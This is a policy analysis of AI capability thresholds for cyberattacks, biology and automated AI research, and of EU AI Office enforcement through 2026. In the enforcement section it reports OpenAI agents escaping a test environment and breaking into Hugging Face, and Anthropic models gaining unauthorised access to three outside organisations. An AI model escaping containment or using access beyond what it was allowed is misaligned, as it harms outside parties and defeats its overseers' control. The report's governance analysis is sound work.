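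The headline figure also leaves out defensive AI, which can filter phishing emails and find flaws before attackers do. If defenders cancelled out half of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to USD 43.1 billion, and if they cancelled out all of it, to about USD 18 billion. The total could also be too low, because it covers only additional attempts. If the attackers behind the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts also used AI and succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, that alone would add USD 20 billion. The estimated harm from unrestricted public access stays above USD 1 billion under all of these changes, which is unsurprising given how low that benchmark is.

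The calculation does not explain why the floor belongs at the simulated attack. For a model that never completes the attack, the paper still gives USD 49.9 billion, because the model's assumed help with phishing and fraud does not depend on that test. By the paper's own benchmark, such a model would be far too dangerous for public access, yet it would be below the floor. The paper acknowledges that the floor does not depend on the dollar figures and justifies it by the change that testers observed in April, when models went from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it. This is a reasonable place to require more scrutiny, but Koessler and colleagues had recommended deriving capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, and the floor was not derived that way.

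### Two releases in April 2026

Anterola and colleagues use the two April models to show what a common floor would change. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, which committed it to adding safeguards, and it published test results against criteria it had set beforehand. Mythos Preview did at least as well in the simulated attack, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it also met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Under the common floor, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

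In practice Anthropic restricted its model more tightly than OpenAI did. About 40 organisations had access to Mythos in early May, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), while OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public with strict guardrails and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version. Applying the paper's factors to GPT-5.5 with safety filters gives about USD 33 billion of added harm a year, compared with USD 0.32 billion for Mythos Preview with vetted customers. The inputs are too rough for ranking companies, but on these figures OpenAI's release was riskier, even though its policy worked as intended.

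A common minimum might therefore have changed little that April. It would have mattered later if Anthropic had wanted to widen access, because Anthropic had chosen its restrictions case by case and its policy had no cyber threshold that would have stopped it from lifting them.

### Biology

The companies' lower biological thresholds are already worded similarly, but they can be hard to apply. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower threshold. It added that many models already gave the "significant help" with novel weapons described in its upper threshold, if that wording is read literally. Anthropic revised the upper threshold in version 3.3 of its policy in May, so the version 3.2 wording that Anterola and colleagues quote was out of date when their paper appeared.

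They decided the evidence was too thin to give a number. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts and losses that analysts can use to correct a bad estimate. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that analysts can't check any part of the formula this way, and experts have to judge how hypothetical attackers would fare.

Tests of the models are also inconclusive. The best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, while experts score about 22%. In Anthropic's trials, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and help from Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. The trials were small, Anthropic gave no margins of error, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

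The paper describes what a future minimum threshold would look like but doesn't set a number for it. Experts would estimate how much a model helps an attacker, and a computer would simulate many scenarios from their estimates. The model would cross the threshold if it at least doubled the attacker's chance of success in a tenth or more of the scenarios, and if the gain came where attackers are now most likely to fail. The doubling is only an example. The threshold would be laxer than SB 53 in one respect, because it is aimed at mass-casualty attacks, while the law applies from just over 50 deaths. A consortium led by FAR.AI is working on the missing estimates.

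### Automated AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a threshold that the companies have already implicitly accepted. They do not calculate expected harm, because automated AI research has no precedent and could lead to harm in many ways. They use OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up, which is laxer than Anthropic's twofold one, and define the floor as AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Google DeepMind's wording, progress "substantially accelerating", is loose enough to fit this definition.

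They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many separate benchmarks. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, so the index should remain usable. The baseline is the trend in a company's scores over a fixed period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. If the period moved forward each year, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and the floor might never be crossed. The speed-up is then:

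(new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ years between the releases ÷ baseline points per year

The earlier model must be at least three months older, and a result of 5 or more crosses the floor.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points a year, so the speed-up is 2.66 and Mythos Preview does not cross the floor. To cross it over three months, Anthropic would have needed a gain of about 20 points, compared with the 16 it achieved in 134 days.

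These figures are approximate. The baseline is based on two models instead of a fitted trend, and the scores were read off a chart in an Anthropic document. Anthropic also used its own selection of benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. The choice of period matters even more. Anthropic's twofold threshold applies to a full year's progress and requires AI to be a plausible cause, so a speed-up of 2.66 does not by itself show that the threshold was crossed. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 138 in February 2025, progress up to Mythos Preview was only about 1.3 times the baseline.

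The index also cannot show why progress has accelerated. A company might simply have bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for this, but argue that faster progress deserves extra precautions whatever its cause, because it increases other risks such as cyberattacks.

Timing is a more serious limitation. A company could stay below the floor by delaying a release, unless auditors can see its unreleased models. Even without delays, the formula only measures progress that has already happened. The paper presents this as a reason for every company to accept the floor, but it also makes the floor a poor warning, because by the time a model crosses it, the company already has a stronger model to continue with. Unlike Anthropic's threshold, the floor doesn't account for projections.

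## The EU Code of Practice and the question of enforcement, from August 2026

The floors proposed in July 2026 are not binding. Anterola and colleagues write that a regulator could enforce them if it had the power to audit companies and impose consequences. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had powers of this kind since 2 August 2026. It can enforce the EU AI Act's requirement that makers of the most advanced general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risks".

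The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) caution in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find a signatory's approach too lax. Independent experts wrote the Code's Safety and Security chapter. One of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, also co-wrote the 2024 paper on risk thresholds that the July method builds on.

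### What a signatory must do

The chapter covers models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. While drafting, the chairs assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

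Each of these companies must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must address four risks: CBRN weapons and accidents, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The July paper does not cover manipulation. Automated AI research is not on the list, but the definition of loss of control includes AI systems that create or improve other AI systems, so a common threshold for automated AI research would belong under that risk.

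Measure 4.1 sets the rules on thresholds. For each specified risk, the company defines "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, although the company may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies that decision. It must also leave a safety margin in case, for example, its tests miss some of what the model can do or users get around the safeguards.

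Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them and repeat the assessment. It may also have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

These duties go further than the Seoul commitments. A signatory can't leave out cyberattacks, because tiers are compulsory for all four specified risks. Anthropic signed the Code, so it must give the AI Office a cyber tier for any model the chapter covers, even though it dropped the category from its public policy in February 2026. Outsiders may never see that tier in full, because signatories publish only a summary of their framework, and only as far as that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

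Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. These estimates could give regulators some of the advance warning that the July formula for automated AI research does not provide.

### Each company still chooses its own tiers

The Code does not set the level of any tier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance so that they cannot adjust their tolerance when a release is due. In an early template, METR offers companies sample wording for their tiers and says they can change it, because the Code does not prescribe any.

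Suppose one signatory sets its lowest cyber tier at taking over a small, undefended network, and another sets it at autonomous attacks on well-defended targets. Both tiers are measurable and describe capabilities. If each company has a model that can do the first but not the second, the stricter company has to add safeguards, while the other may release its model without them. The AI Office could challenge the laxer company's justification, but the Code sets no common level that it could cite.

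Setting tiers in advance also constrains a company less than it seems to, because the company can rewrite them between models if it records how and why in a changelog and sends the AI Office the new version within five business days.

In July 2026, CeSIA's newsletter *Attachez vos ceintures* made the same complaint, objecting that developers assess themselves against "acceptable risk" thresholds of their own making, whereas nobody may sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without third-party certification. CeSIA is right about the thresholds but overstates its case when it adds that AI models face no mandatory independent evaluation at all. Signatories must usually give independent evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. But these evaluators do not certify a model before its release, and they have no common threshold to test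 it against.

### How a common floor could enter the Code

The quickest way would be through the Code's references to the "state of the art", because the text would not have to change. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to model risks, estimate harm and test models. The Code distinguishes this from "best practice", which is whatever the companies accept as best. State of the art means the forefront of research, governance and technology, so a method from outside researchers could qualify without the companies' consent.

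If the AI Office decided that the simulated network attack in the July paper was state of the art, signatories would have to run it or a test at least as good. They would then share a measurement but not necessarily a threshold, because the Code requires only that tiers be "appropriate", and its definition of that word leaves room for ordinary best practice. The argument would also be hard to make for biological weapons, since Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold.

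Commission guidance could fill part of this gap. The Code is to be read in accordance with AI Office guidance, and the chairs urged the office to provide it continuously. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, could serve as a model. It interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and includes a checklist. A similar report on Measure 4.1 could describe an appropriate cyber tier and say when the AI Office would expect a company to justify a laxer one. The AI Office could first discuss it in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that it chairs. But Measure 4.1 has companies define the tiers, and they could contest guidance that did this for them.

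Only a revision of the Code could put the floor into Measure 4.1 itself. The chairs suggested emergency updates in very rare cases and regular reviews about every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. A revised text would be the hardest for signatories to reinterpret, but it could also drive them away, because signing is voluntary. For cyberattacks, guidance that names a test and a presumptive threshold looks like the most practical first step.

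### Who signed and who did not

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral AI promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so by the end of 2025. Under the Code, it must keep that promise if it makes a model with systemic risk.

Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not listed as signatories either. The AI Act still applies to non-signatories that offer their models in the EU, but they have to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. A minimum standard in the Code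 would therefore affect Meta or Moonshot only indirectly, as a benchmark for judging their alternative means of compliance.

This is a serious gap for models with downloadable weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has completed the simulated attack, and according to CeSIA's newsletter, the company published no safety evaluation. The Code also exempts signatories from protecting a model against theft if a more capable one is available for download. The exemption is sensible for a single model, since a thief could get a better one for free, but it lets a company that hasn't signed the Code weaken signatories' duties by releasing a more capable model.

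### CeSIA's part in the Code

CeSIA contributed to the drafting of the Code and, by its own account, some of its recommendations were included verbatim. Segerie also evaluates harmful manipulation for the AI Office, which gives him experience of the regulator's technical work. These ties mean that CeSIA is not a disinterested judge of the Code or of the office that enforces it.

On 9 July 2026 CeSIA and six other European organisations sent an open letter to the president of the Commission. According to CeSIA's summary, the letter asked Europe to diligently enforce the rules it had already written. This is a more modest request than common thresholds, which would need the same enforcement. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired one of the working groups behind the safety chapter, Stuart Russell, and Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led the European Parliament's work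 on the AI Act.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but so far it has mainly asked questions.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Makers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Her summary did not mention risk tiers.

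Two incidents from the summer then became the first test of the rules. OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Euronews report, says that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents but the AI Office found them insufficient.

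On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that requests for information are the usual first step and that investigations may follow. The word "investigating", used in October, may therefore have been too strong. After the Euronews report, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction.

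It is also unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

Whether the AI Office can enforce duties before a model's release matters for a common minimum standard on automated AI research, because a company can use its strongest model for research long before releasing it. Signatories have accepted duties that begin during development, but if the lawyers are right, the AI Office may have little power to enforce them before release.

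California's law, SB 53, leaves more to the companies than the EU Code does. It has a common definition of catastrophe, but it holds each company to its own safety framework. A company can comply by following a lax framework, and is in breach if it promises more and falls short, so it has a reason to promise less. The Code at least requires a company to justify its tiers to a regulator, even if the regulator has no common number to compare them with.

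### How the companies' policies changed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The Code still requires it to stop if it finds a model's systemic risk unacceptable, whatever its competitors do. Virkkunen restated this rule on 1 December, and Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports her saying that the Commission would use its full powers to enforce it. But Anthropic defines the risk tiers that determine what is unacceptable, and so decides how strict the duty is.

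In September OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had an equivalent level when the July paper appeared, so if either built an equally capable model, its own policy might not require the same response. The proposed floor would not resolve this difference between policies, since far weaker models can already complete the simulated attack.

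The rating also matters under Measure 4.1, which requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so if OpenAI uses the same levels in the framework it gives the AI Office, it now has to add a higher one. A company can therefore keep raising its top tier as its models improve, which Segerie wants common definitions to prevent. OpenAI has also announced that it will rewrite its safety rules.

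From February to July 2026, the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks moved further apart because Anthropic dropped the category. Their wording on automated AI research became more similar once Anthropic removed its computing-power formula, but the companies still promised different responses.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call had asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. There were many proposals by then, including a model treaty published by the Future of Life Institute. CeSIA worked on the treaty's red lines, which include bans on autonomous cyberweapons and on help with weapons of mass destruction. CeSIA also analysed 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI and found more support for binding instruments than for voluntary ones, even among companies. However, the submissions came from anyone who chose to take part, and they do not commit any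 government.

Governments agreed to more limited measures. China founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined, and CeSIA suggests in its newsletter that the organization could lead to international standards. The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and leading American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither the dialogue nor the accord, as announced, sets a shared capability threshold or a binding red line.

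On 1 December, thirty days before the Call's deadline, EU ministers were still calling for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report. Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to initiate the agreement.
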